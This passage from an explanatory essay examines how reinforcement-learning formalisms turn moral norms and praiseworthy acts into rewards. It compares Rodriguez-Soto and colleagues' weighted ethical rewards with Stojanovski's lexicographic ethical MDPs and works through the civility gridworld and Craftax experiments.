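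- Whether an act is required depends on what else the agent could do. If you can reach only one of two drowning children, you should pull that child out. If you could just as easily save both, saving only one is wrong. Saving the first child is equally good in both cases.

Berker mentions a widely cited psychology study by Cushman, Young and Hauser that ignored these differences. Its participants rated acts on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). A 3 or a 5 on this scale is hard to interpret, because an act cannot be slightly forbidden or almost obligatory.

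Knoks and Slavkovik apply the five contrasts to reinforcement learning, though their table reverses the last one and makes goodness depend on the alternatives. The contrasts matter there because a reward is a number. Like goodness but unlike requirement, it comes in degrees, has a zero point and can be positive or negative, so it is unclear whether a reward can express a duty.

Berker's main thesis also complicates the name "evaluative reward", because it places words such as "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy" in a third family, the fitting. An act is praiseworthy if praise is a fitting response to it. Praise can be fitting without being required, just as thirty cats in a rescue centre can all be lovable without anyone being obliged to love each of them. Being praiseworthy also differs from being good. If an agent knocks garbage into a bin by accident, the result is good, but praise would be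 out of place.

The 2022 paper mixes these ideas. It describes the evaluative dimension as how praiseworthy or blameworthy an act is, which concerns fitting responses, but defines the evaluation function as measuring how far an act promotes or demotes the moral value, which concerns goodness. The difference matters because the function's scale runs from −1 to 1. Good and bad are opposites, so they can share one scale. But Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, argues that "unfitting" only means "not fitting", so an act that doesn't merit praise need not merit blame. Praise and blame are also separate responses, and an act such as a reckless rescue might merit some of each, while a single number can record only the balance. The formalism is therefore easier to defend if we take its scores to measure how much civility an act promotes, and treat "praiseworthy" as a loose name for a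 high score.

### Are the two dimensions equally important?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this literature to support two claims. The first is that a full moral judgment of an act needs both a normative and an evaluative dimension. They cite Chisholm, the philosopher William Frankena (1973), and Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2016) for this, and take from Heyd the idea that the normative dimension sets the minimum. The second is that the two dimensions are equally important, for which they cite Chisholm, Frankena, the Etzionis, and a 2011 book by van de Poel and Royakkers. Because of this supposed equality, they simply add the normative and evaluative rewards.

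The first claim is well supported, but it doesn't imply the second. A cake needs both flour and salt, and not in equal amounts.

Chisholm's scheme sorts acts into categories but gives no weights for adding them up, and he declined to rank the categories by value. *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne* (1994), a Polish article on evaluative and deontic concepts, quotes him as denying that a supererogatory act must be better than an obligatory one, or an offence better than a forbidden act. This makes sense, since a small favour may well matter less than keeping a solemn promise. But his denial that one category always outranks another doesn't imply that the two count equally. Adding the rewards lets one act with the highest score make up for one broken norm, and Chisholm's refusal to rank the categories doesn't support that rate of exchange or any other.

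The paper cites Frankena and the Etzionis as treating the two dimensions as equal, but it quotes no passage and describes no argument in which they do so. It cites them earlier for a different claim, that both dimensions are needed.

Heyd isn't on the list, and his account fits the claim badly. If duty is a minimum, the natural reading is that an agent should meet it first and then pursue ideals as far as it still can. For example, someone who gives away money they owe a creditor hasn't gone beyond the call of duty, even if the money goes to charity. But Heyd doesn't say that duty always takes priority, so his account doesn't establish the opposite view either.

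Equal weights are a reasonable default for a designer who doesn't rank the normative or evaluative reward above the other, but that choice is the designer's own and doesn't come from the philosophers they cite. In many environments, the weights don't affect which policies score best on the combined ethical reward. If a policy breaks no norms and also earns the highest possible evaluative reward, it will have the highest total for any positive weights, because no other policy scores higher on either part. The weights start to matter when no single policy does best on both.

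## How are norms and praise turned into rewards?

Philosophers who separate duty from praise don't assign numerical values to either. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published a procedure for calculating these values. The designer writes a list of norms and a list of scores, and simple formulas turn them into the normative and evaluative rewards.

### A moral value as norms and scores

The procedure starts with a formal moral value, a pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each labelling one action as prohibited (Prh), permitted (Per) or obligatory (Obl). E is the action evaluation function, which scores an action from −1, if it strongly demotes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. For civility, N contains the single norm Prh(hit), and the scores are E(bin) = 1 and E(hit) = −1.

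A consistency rule requires prohibited acts to score below zero and obligatory acts to score at least zero. A designer therefore can't prohibit an act they also score as good, and no act can be both prohibited and obligatory.

Two obligations can still clash because an agent performs only one action per step. If one norm obliges it to hand back a lost wallet and another obliges it to help someone up, and it could do either now, it has to break one of them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the designer has left out norms that exclude each other. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they reason that a true moral dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides it wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But the wallet case isn't a true dilemma, because the agent could help the person up first and hand back the wallet a moment later. A norm of the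 form Obl(hand back) doesn't allow for this delay, so the designer has to make sure that only one obligation applies at a time.

In their 2020 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used richer norms, each with a condition for when it applied and a penalty for breaking it, and the evaluation could be any real number. Their consistency rule was also stricter, requiring permitted acts to score at least zero. They dropped this requirement in 2022, which allowed acts to be permitted but blameworthy.

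Dropping the condition also means that actions have to be defined partly by their circumstances. In the 2020 civility game, the agent could move or push in three directions, and the same push could land the garbage in a bin or on a person, depending on where everyone stood. The norm therefore applied only when the other agent was adjacent and the garbage was in front. In the 2022 paper, norms and scores depend on the action alone, so "hit" and "bin" have to be names for pushes in particular circumstances. Those circumstances enter the formulas only through the set of actions available in each state. The 2022 paper stresses that the same act can be blameworthy in one context and not in another. In practice, somebody makes that judgment when deciding which pushes to call "hit", before any formula applies.

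### Turning norms into penalties

Each norm n has a penalty function P_n(s, a), which depends on the state s and the action a that the agent takes there. Its value is:

- −1 if n prohibits a and the agent does a;
- −1 if n makes some other action obligatory, that action is available in s, and the agent does a instead;
- 0 otherwise.

The normative reward is the sum of the penalties over all the norms:

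R_N(s, a) = Σ P_n(s, a)

The agent loses 1 point for every norm it breaks. If the designer prohibits both hitting people and whistling at night, the agent loses as much for whistling as for hitting. Listing the more serious norm twice doesn't increase the penalty, because N is a set and a norm consists only of a label and an action, so the second copy is the same norm. The agent can lose more than 1 point in a single step only if it also leaves obligations undone.

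As with the weights on duty and praise, equal penalties are harmless if the agent can keep every norm and still earn the highest possible praise. But if every available course of action breaks some norm, the size of the penalties determines which violations the agent commits, and equal penalties lead it to commit the fewest violations rather than the least serious ones.

A designer can use graded penalties within the wider formalism. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* restates the definition of an ethical multi-objective MDP, which requires a normative reward that penalises violations but doesn't fix the penalty at 1.

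Obligations raise a problem of timing because the agent receives a penalty at every step where it could comply and doesn't, whereas a prohibited act brings one penalty each time the agent performs it. Suppose the designer counts returning lost property as part of civility, and the agent has a wallet it could return at any step. With a discount factor of 0.7, the agent loses 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 points if it delays for three steps and 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33 points, if it never returns the wallet, compared with 1 point for hitting somebody with garbage on the first step.

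A growing penalty makes some sense, since the owner is worse off the longer the wallet is missing. But its size also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If each step lasts half as long, and the designer raises the discount factor to about 0.84 so that a minute's delay discounts a reward as much as before, the total penalty for never returning the wallet rises to about 6.12 points. The penalty for hitting someone is still 1, so shortening the steps has nearly doubled the relative seriousness of keeping the wallet.

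The penalty sensibly applies only where the obligatory action is available, so the agent isn't penalised for failing to do what it cannot do at that moment. But if the agent can hand back the wallet only when it is standing next to the owner, it can avoid the penalty by walking down another street. The 2020 penalty depended on the norm's condition and didn't check whether the action was available. With a condition such as "has someone else's wallet", the agent would still have been penalised on the other street, but an honest agent would also have been penalised for each step of its walk to the owner.

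An obligation must also end once the agent has fulfilled it. Handing back the wallet stops the penalties only if that action then becomes unavailable. If an agent obliged to greet a neighbour could repeat the greeting, it would lose a point whenever it did anything else. The state has to record that the agent has already greeted the neighbour, and the designer has to remove the greeting from the actions available afterwards.

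Permissions have no effect on the rewards. In law, a permission often serves as an exception to a general ban, as when only ambulances may drive down a closed street. But here, if N prohibits an action, adding a permission for special cases would leave the penalty in place. The designer has to give the exceptional case a separate action name that the prohibition doesn't cover.

### Turning scores into praise

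The evaluative reward keeps an action's score if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative:

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

This holds for any action available in the state. The ethical reward is the sum R_N + R_E. The table gives this sum for five kinds of act, assuming that no other norm applies. The rows for hitting and for using the bin come from the civility game. The wallet norm and the score of −0.4 were added for illustration.

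| Kind of act | Example | E | R_N | R_E | R_N + R_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Hitting the other agent with garbage | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Obligatory and done | Handing back the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obligatory and omitted | Walking on with the wallet | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Supererogatory | Putting the garbage in the bin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permitted but blameworthy | Leaving garbage where people must step around it | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

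Handing back the wallet gets zero only because the designer gave it a score of zero. The consistency rule would also allow 0.5, which would earn the agent half a point for doing its duty. A designer who thinks doing one's duty earns no praise has to set the scores of obligatory acts to zero by hand, while one who thinks some duties are hard enough to deserve praise can give them a positive score.

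The agent gets the same total for returning a wallet as for leaving garbage in people's way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ignore mild blame because doing so leaves the agent's choices open, and this reason is stronger than it looks. The embedding later multiplies the ethical rewards by a weight large enough for them to override the task, so an agent that lost even 0.1 points for a permitted but mildly uncivil act would avoid it almost as strictly as a prohibited one.

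The reason doesn't apply to prohibited acts, but the formula removes their negative scores too. The agent loses 1 point for hitting someone whether the designer scores hitting at −1 or at −0.01. If the formula kept negative scores for prohibited acts only, hitting scored at −1 would total −2, and a trivial offence scored at −0.1 would total −1.1. Penalties would then reflect how bad an act is, and the agent would still lose no points for permitted acts.

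As it stands, the negative half of the scale is used only in the consistency rule and is never passed to the agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that this saves work, because the designer needs to score only the acts they consider praiseworthy, which are usually a small part of everything an agent can do.

A violation and the most praiseworthy possible act each count for 1 point, but because of discounting they balance only if they happen at the same step. In the 2022 civility game, using the bin earns a reward of 1, but the agent that always uses it has an evaluative total of 0.24 from the starting position. This equals a reward of 1 on the fifth step with a discount factor of 0.7, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. The agent that throws the garbage without regard for whom it hits has a normative total of −0.5, which fits an undiscounted hit on the first step in half of all games. So the throw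 counts for more partly because it comes sooner. If the path to the bin were longer, the praise would be discounted further, even though the act would be just as civil and take more effort.

### Scoring what an act brings about

Stojanovski and colleagues published the other formalism called an ethical MDP in 2024. In this version, the designer starts from several moral values and has no separate list of norms. An "ethical context" records whether the agent regards each value as positive, negative or neutral. Honesty would normally be positive and greed negative, while obedience could be either, depending on the agent's ethics. The formalism treats all the values as equally important.

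For each value, the designer then assigns every transition (a state, an action and the resulting state) a "moral worth" of 1 if the transition promotes the value, −1 if it demotes the value and 0 if it does neither. The reward is a list of four counts: good caused (positive values promoted), harm caused (negative values promoted), good undone (positive values demoted) and harm repaired (negative values demoted).

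Stojanovski and colleagues compare policies in lexicographic order, which means that a lower objective counts only between options that tie on every higher one. The agent first minimises harm, and only among the least harmful policies does it maximise good. Net harm is

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Without the last term, an agent that did harm and then repaired it would have the same score as one that never did any. With the term, the repair makes up for most of the harm at best.

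Their example has three policies, named after colours. Leaving out discounting, the counts are as follows.

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 + ε |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Blue comes first, green second and red last, although red does the most good.

In *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, a longer French account of the same approach, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023) explain why they don't add everything up as the Barcelona group does. They argue that if every policy involves violations, a sum may rank a policy with many violations and many praiseworthy acts equal to one with few of each. Ignoring discounting, five violations and five fully praiseworthy acts total zero, as do one violation and one such act. The four counts distinguish these cases, and the lexicographic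 order favours the agent that did less harm.

Moral worth can also represent an act that does both good and harm. Several steps in the three-policy example promote both a positive and a negative value. In a formal moral value, a prohibited act must have a negative score, so it can never earn praise. If the agent clears the path for a wheelchair user by throwing the garbage at a bystander, the two-part reward penalizes the throw and gives no credit for clearing the path.

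Because moral worth depends on the resulting state, it can also distinguish an accident from a choice. Stojanovski and colleagues use this to model virtue ethics, in which the agent should follow an exemplary path through the states. If the agent chooses the right action but chance takes it off the path, it demotes a positive value. If it chooses a different action, it also promotes a negative value and so causes harm. The two-part reward depends only on the state and the action, so an agent that chooses the right action gets the same points whether or not chance takes it off the path.

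The French version can also represent minor incivility, which the evaluative reward prevents. Suppose the designer treats civility as a positive value and violence as a negative one. Leaving garbage in people's way and carrying it to the verge tie on the harm criterion, because neither does violence. But leaving it there demotes civility and scores lower on the good criterion, so the agent carries it to the verge. The agent does this even when it is in a hurry, because its task comes third in the order.

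Putting the task last can substantially reduce task value. Stojanovski and colleagues tested their model on a simulated car that had to make three journeys through a town, and measured how much task value the car lost by acting ethically. A ban on high speed reduced task value by 26% to 34%. A ban on driving at normal or high speed among many pedestrians didn't reduce it, because the best routes already complied. Both bans together reduced it by 36% to 44%, more than the first alone, because some of the slower routes that the first ban allowed broke the second. These percentages depend on how the designer sets the task reward, as Stojanovski and colleagues note, so they are a poor guide to how much task value ethical driving would lose in a real town.

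The two-part reward also has the advantage that its praise comes in degrees, so a designer can give holding a door 0.1 and carrying a stranger's shopping home 0.8. In the 2024 model, either act promotes kindness by exactly 1, unless the designer splits kindness into several values. Stojanovski's *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents* uses the same approach without this limit. It lets a transition promote or demote a value by any amount and gives each value a weight. In one example, Anna finds out that Bob is lying to Claire, and telling Claire the truth can count for twice as much as respecting Bob's privacy.

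A more lasting difference is that the two-part reward separates broken norms from other bad results. Stojanovski and colleagues represent a duty with a negative value, which the agent promotes whenever it could do its duty but does something else. Neglecting a duty then adds 1 to the harm count, as does any other harm, so the total alone doesn't show whether the agent broke a promise or did damage that no norm prohibited. In the two-part reward, a normative total below zero always means that the agent broke a norm, provided the designer keeps that total separate from the praise.

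The two models also suit different algorithms. Stojanovski and colleagues compute policies with value iteration, which calculates the value of each action from known transition probabilities. They run it once for harm, again for good using only the actions kept after the first run, and a third time for the task. The designer therefore needs a model of the environment. The Barcelona group's designer also needs one to calculate the ethical weight, but the agent doesn't, because it can learn from the merged reward by Q-learning.

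## Which policies count as ethical, and what does the agent learn?

Once the designer has written the normative and evaluative rewards, every policy has three totals: V_0 for the task, V_N for the norms and V_E for praise. We still need a standard for which policies are good enough, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy. They then prove that, with enough weight on the ethical rewards, the highest-scoring policy is always ethical.

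### Ethical and ethical-optimal policies

In the 2021 paper, a policy π* is ethical if it has the highest attainable normative total and also the highest attainable evaluative total:

V_N(π*) = max V_N(π) and V_E(π*) = max V_E(π)

Each maximum is taken over all policies π. An ethical policy must reach both, so a policy that follows every norm but earns slightly less than the maximum praise is not ethical.

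In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the second requirement and replaced the first with V_N = 0. The normative reward is never positive, so its expected total, V_N, can be zero only if the agent has no chance of breaking a norm.

The two definitions agree wherever the agent can keep all its norms. Suppose instead that every possible first action breaks at least one norm and loses the agent 1 point. A policy with V_N = −1 can still be ethical under the 2021 definition, because no policy has a higher V_N, but no policy in that environment is ethical under the 2022 definition. The 2021 paper describes an ethical policy in words as one that abides by all the norms and is as praiseworthy as possible, which fits the 2022 formula better than its own.

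Ethical policies can still differ in how well they do the task. An agent that puts the garbage in the bin and then strolls around before going to work has the same ethical totals as one that goes straight there. An ethical-optimal policy is one with the highest V_0 among the ethical policies. There may be several, but they all have the same value vector, so V_N, V_E and V_0 don't depend on which one the agent learns.

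Under this definition, task performance matters only when the agent is choosing between equally ethical policies. An unethical policy cannot qualify, however much better it performs the task.

### The existence condition

Both papers assume that at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues link this assumption to the principle that "ought" implies "can", since the agent must be able to behave ethically if we want it to.

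The existence condition is stronger than that explanation suggests, because it requires a single policy to achieve both the highest V_N and the highest V_E. A finite environment always has a policy that maximizes V_N and a policy that maximizes V_E, but these may be different policies. The condition therefore rules out environments in which the agent must break a norm to earn the most praise, even if it could easily keep every norm by accepting less praise.

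A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check the condition by solving three ordinary MDPs, one with only the normative reward, one with only the evaluative reward, and one with their sum. If the best total in the third equals the sum of the best totals in the first two from every state, some policy achieves both of those totals. In the 2021 civility game, the best normative total from the start is 0, the best evaluative total is 2.4, and the best sum is 2.4, so the condition holds there.

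### Why maximising the sum maximises both totals

The designer wants to add the two ethical rewards, but in a sum, a high value of one can mask a low value of the other. The existence condition prevents this. N* is the highest attainable V_N, and E* is the highest attainable V_E.

1. No policy has V_N above N* or V_E above E*, so no policy has a sum above N* + E*.
2. By the existence condition, some policy has both V_N = N* and V_E = E*. The highest attainable sum is therefore exactly N* + E*.
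3. Take any policy that reaches this sum. If its V_N were below N*, its V_E would have to be above E* to make up the difference, which is impossible. The same holds the other way round.
4. So the policy has V_N = N* and V_E = E*, which makes it ethical.

For example, if N* = 0 and E* = 2.4, a policy with a normative total of −1 would need an evaluative total of 3.4 to reach the same sum of 2.4, but no policy has that evaluative total.

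The 2022 paper calls this result specification soundness. It shows that if an agent with no task learned an optimal policy from R_N + R_E alone, that policy would be ethical. The same holds for any positive weights on the two rewards.

Without the existence condition, the second step fails, and a policy could reach the highest sum by breaking a norm to gain evaluative reward.

### Why a large enough weight makes the agent ethical

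The agent also has a task, so the designer gives it the combined reward R_0 + w(R_N + R_E), where w is the ethical weight. A policy's score is then V_0 + w(V_N + V_E). If w is too small, an unethical policy can get the highest score by doing the task better. By the second main theorem, if the existence condition holds, a single value of w is large enough to prevent this for every unethical policy.

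To see why, compare an ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one from the same starting position:

1. The unethical policy has a lower sum V_N + V_E. Call the shortfall D.
2. It may have a higher task total. Call the gain G.
3. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher score when wD is greater than G, which means when w is greater than G/D.
4. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. One of the unethical ones has the largest G/D, and any w above that number defeats them all.
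5. Only ethical policies are left. They all have the same ethical sum, so the one with the highest V_0 wins, and that is an ethical-optimal policy.

Allowing policies that choose actions at random doesn't change the result. Their totals are averages of totals that deterministic policies already reach, so mixing a lower-scoring policy with the highest-scoring one can only lower the score.

The 2021 proof uses this elimination argument. The 2022 proof compares two policies while gradually shifting weight from the task to ethics. The unethical policy scores higher at the start of the shift, and the ethical-optimal policy scores higher by the end. The difference between their scores changes continuously, so it must be zero at some weight, and the ethical-optimal policy scores higher at every weight beyond that.

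A large enough weight always exists, but it may have to be very large. Suppose a shortcut gains the agent 5 task points but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a violation, which loses the agent 1 point. Then G is 5 and D is 0.001, so the weight has to exceed 5,000. The smaller the chance of a violation, the more weight the designer needs to rule out the shortcut.

The theorem is also surprising, because a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable policy. Suppose three policies have the totals (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. The third is a sensible compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both objectives. Yet with equal weights it scores 8 against their 10, and with unequal weights it falls further behind the better of the two, so no weights select it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the set of policies that are best for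 at least one choice of weights the "convex hull". The compromise policy lies outside this set. An ethical-optimal policy always lies inside it because no policy has a higher ethical total, so the designer can select it by giving the ethical objective enough weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the smallest sufficient weight from the convex hull.

This second proof does not require two ethical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the theorem for an agent with a single ethical reward function and one weight. Both versions deal with one moral value at a time. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the approach to several values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*.

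### One weight and one merged reward

The designer could give the norms and the praise separate weights, w_N and w_E. In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed that one shared weight is always enough. The soundness proof shows that, under the existence condition, the sum R_N + R_E already identifies the ethical policies, so the designer can treat it as one ethical reward and search for a single weight. Other pairs of weights may also work, and some of them are smaller.

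The agent receives only one number per step. In the 2021 civility game, it loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, where it gains 20. The normative reward is −10 for throwing garbage at the other agent, and the evaluative reward is 10 for putting it in the bin. With an ethical weight of 0.71, these become −7.1 and 7.1. A step on which the agent uses the bin brings −1 + 7.1 = 6.1 points, and a step on which it throws garbage at the other agent brings −1 − 7.1 = −8.1. The signal does not label the first as praise or the second as a penalty. An agent that threw garbage at the other agent and then used the bin would regain 6.1 of the 8.1 points it had lost.

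Because the normative and evaluative rewards are separate, the definition of an ethical policy can require the best V_N as well as the best V_E, so praise cannot make up for broken norms. During learning, the agent receives a single reward that combines the two, so their separation no longer prevents this trade-off. Instead, the existence condition prevents it by guaranteeing that the agent can earn the most praise without breaking a norm.

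### The 2021 civility game

The group applied this method to the civility game in 2021 and obtained three policies. The table gives their totals from the starting position and the weights for which each has the highest score.

| Policy | What the agent does | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the garbage away without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
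| Regimented | Never hits the other agent, but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The Regimented policy breaks no norm but isn't ethical under either definition, because its evaluative total is 0 and the agent could have reached 2.4.

The totals fit simple assumptions about when the agent acts. With the discount factor of 0.7 that the group reports for this game in 2022, V_0 is 4.67 if the agent loses a point on each of three steps and then collects its 20 points. V_0 falls to 2.27 if the agent takes one step longer and to 0.59 if it takes two steps longer. As in the 2022 version, the evaluative total fits an agent that uses the bin on the fifth step. The normative total of −10 means that the Unethical agent always hits the other agent on the first step.

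We can check the thresholds by comparing scores. The Unethical policy scores 4.67 − 10w and the Regimented policy scores 2.27 for every w, so they tie at w = 0.24. The Ethical policy scores 0.59 + 2.4w, which equals the Regimented score at w = 0.7.

These numbers follow from the timetable. On the fifth step, the Regimented agent collects its 20 points, while the Ethical agent loses a point and gets 10w for using the bin. The Ethical agent collects its own 20 points one step later, when they are worth 14, so it is 7 task points behind. The 10w more than makes up for this when w is above 0.7.

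Keeping the norm also delays the agent by one step, but the Regimented agent has to avoid the hit on the first step and doesn't lose the 7 points until the fourth. Discounted back to the start, that loss is only 7 × 0.7³ ≈ 2.4 points, so a penalty of 10w outweighs it once w is above 0.24. The designer needs almost three times as much weight to get the garbage into the bin as to protect the other agent. Both ethical rewards have the same size, and the difference in weight is due entirely to timing.

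The group chose w = 0.71, just above the threshold, and trained the agent with Q-learning. The agent learned to take the garbage to the bin.

### Giving norms and praise separate weights

With one shared weight, it is hard to see which of the two ethical rewards is responsible for the result, so we give the normative reward the weight w_N and the evaluative reward the weight w_E. Using the same three value vectors, the Unethical policy then scores 4.67 − 10w_N, the Regimented policy 2.27, and the Ethical policy 0.59 + 2.4w_E.

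| w_N | w_E | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | −2.43 | 2.27 | 2.29 | Ethical |
| 100 | 0 | −995.33 | 2.27 | 0.59 | Regimented |
| 0 | 1.6 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 4.43 | Unethical |
| 0 | 1.8 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 4.91 | Ethical |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.29 | Ethical |

If praise has no weight, the Ethical policy can never score higher than the Regimented one. Neither policy breaks the norm, so neither is penalized, and the Regimented agent arrives sooner. Raising the penalty, by any amount, would therefore not make the agent take the garbage to the bin.

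If norms have no weight (w_N = 0), the Ethical policy is the best of the three once w_E is above 1.7, because 0.59 + 2.4w_E is then greater than 4.67. The agent then avoids hitting the other agent even though there is no penalty for doing so. This works because there is only one piece of garbage, which the agent can either throw at somebody or put in the bin, and the bin earns more reward. With two pieces, the agent might throw one to clear the path and put the other in the bin, since the throw would carry no penalty.

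The last row shows that a shared weight can be larger than necessary for the norm. With w_E = 0.71, a normative weight of 0.25 is enough, about a third of the shared weight. In this game, the reward for using the bin determines how large the shared weight has to be, and using the same weight for the norm is a convenience.

The group searched only for policies that are best when the two weights are equal, so these comparisons may omit policies that score higher when the weights differ. For example, a hypothetical policy could hit the other agent but still use the bin as early as the Ethical policy does and reach the destination a step sooner, giving it the vector (2.27, −10, 2.4). With a shared weight w, it would score 2.27 − 7.6w, which is always below the Regimented policy's 2.27, so the published search would not have found it. With no normative weight, it would score 2.27 + 2.4w_E and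 always beat the Ethical policy.

The game may contain no such policy, but the threshold of 1.7 and the result for weights of 0.25 and 0.71 hold only among the three published policies. The finding about penalties alone is more secure because it compares two known policies, and the Regimented one ranks above the Ethical one whatever other policies are available.

### The 2022 version of the game

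With the 2022 rewards of −1 for hitting and 1 for using the bin, the group obtained new totals. Its table lists only the sum of the norm and praise totals as the ethical entry, but writes out both parts:

| Policy | V_0 | V_N + V_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 + 0 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 + 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 + 0.24 | above 7 |

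The second threshold is ten times its old value because the ethical rewards are ten times smaller. The first threshold has risen more than twentyfold, from 0.24 to 5.2, so the change of scale can't fully explain its increase.

The values suggest that the other agent's random start explains the rest. The Unethical agent now seems to hit the other agent in only half the games, whereas the 2021 figures imply a hit in every game. The Regimented policy has also changed and now earns some praise. Its task total of 1.43 is exactly halfway between 2.27 and 0.59, and its evaluative total is half that of the Ethical policy. These totals would result if the agent used the bin in half the games and pushed the garbage harmlessly aside in the other half, depending on where the other agent was. The paper describes the policy only as one that complies with the norm, so this explanation is an inference from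 the totals.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues again trained the agent by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.7, for 5,000 iterations. The agent mostly chose the action that looked best but sometimes tried another at random. Its reward totals settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes, and it learned to take the garbage to the bin.

The paper reports this experiment inconsistently. Its worked example gives a weight of 7.1, but its discussion of the training run gives a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical total of 2.4 instead of 0.24. Both figures from the discussion match the 2021 rewards of 10 and −10, and most likely come from that earlier scale. With a weight of 0.71 and the 2022 rewards, the Unethical policy would have scored about 4.3 and the Ethical one about 0.8, so the agent should have learned to throw the garbage. The inconsistency doesn't cast doubt on the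 theorem, because the merged reward is the same either way: 0.71 × 10 and 7.1 × 1 both equal 7.1.

### How much a small gridworld can show

The training runs add little to the proofs. The calculation shows that the Ethical policy has the highest score, and Q-learning finds the highest-scoring policy given enough practice, so the agent was bound to learn it. A different result would have indicated a programming error or too little training. The runs do show that 5,000 iterations are enough for a game of this size.

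Rodríguez Soto calls the game a small toy environment but also writes that it presents all the problems a learning agent faces in ethical decision-making. That claim is hard to accept because the game has one norm and one praiseworthy act, and the two never conflict. The designer also knows every transition probability and can list the relevant policies in a three-row table.

The guarantee also leaves little room for error when the weight is close to the minimum. In 2022 the group looked for the smallest sufficient weight to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original. But at w = 0.71 in the 2021 game, the Ethical policy scores 2.29 and the Regimented policy 2.27, so an agent that learned a policy within 1% of the best score might leave the garbage out of the bin. More training can close this gap for Q-learning with a small table, but a neural network may never close it,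 so its designer would do better to choose a much larger weight. At w = 2, the Ethical policy scores 5.39 and the Regimented policy still scores 2.27. The larger weight doesn't change which policy is best, because all ethical policies have the same ethical sum.

The guarantee also does not cover the agent's behavior while it is still learning. A Q-learning agent learns the penalty for hitting people by hitting them, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a real street.

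A few tests go beyond the civility game. Rodríguez Soto's thesis includes a 2022 study led by Eric Roselló-Marín, which the researchers present as the first application of the method "outside toy problems". A chatbot asks a player questions about a game of Pong during the game. The moral value is respect, which here means not interrupting the player when they are highly engaged. The chatbot learned to avoid disturbing the player, and a higher percentage of its questions got valid answers than with a chatbot that had no ethical reward. The player was simulated using rules and probabilities that the researchers had set, so the result depends on how well those describe real players. Being respectful also helped the chatbot with its task, because badly timed questions tended to go unanswered. In the civility game, by contrast, each step towards better conduct lowers the task total.

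*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* independently applies the embedding in another gridworld, as a comparison for a different kind of agent. In this gridworld, an agent delivering a package should avoid pushing people off a bridge and should rescue those who fall into the water.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests weighted ethical penalties in a much larger world. The researchers name the 2021 paper as the closest earlier work. Their agents are neural networks that play Craftax, a survival game with changing landscapes, for a billion steps. In one experiment, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation with a penalty of 10, multiplied by a weight from 0.1 to 10. With no penalty, the agent killed at least one in 95% of episodes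 and had an average game score of 37.1. With a weight of 0.1, it still did so in 76% of episodes and scored 35.3. The largest weights brought violations close to zero and lowered the score to about 31.

This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, since the agent has a reason to break the norm unless the weight is large enough. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because neural networks aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so the researchers can only report a result "close to zero".

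The difference between zero and nearly zero matters because V_N is an average. Suppose one agent breaks one norm in every game, and another breaks ten norms in one game out of ten and none in the rest. Without discounting, both have an average normative total of −1. The 2022 definition rejects both agents. If −1 were the best attainable total, the 2021 definition would treat them as equally good on norms, even though the second agent's violations all fall on the people in a tenth of the games.

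Singh and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in practice. The agent with a weight of 0.1 killed more than one creature in 13.8% of episodes, and in the worst tenth of its episodes it killed 2.2 on average. The researchers trained another agent with a limit of one kill that applied within each episode. This agent exceeded the limit in only 0.4% of episodes, and its average score was slightly lower, at 34.2. They argue that designers should look at how violations are spread across episodes as well as at the average, because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another.

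A policy with V_N = 0 has no such bad episodes. They can occur when a learned policy only comes close to 0, as we should expect in any world too large for tabular learning. The Craftax agents also received only penalties, with no counterpart to the reward for using the bin, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent in a large world would learn to do everything praiseworthy that it could.

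## What happens when the most praised course breaks a norm?

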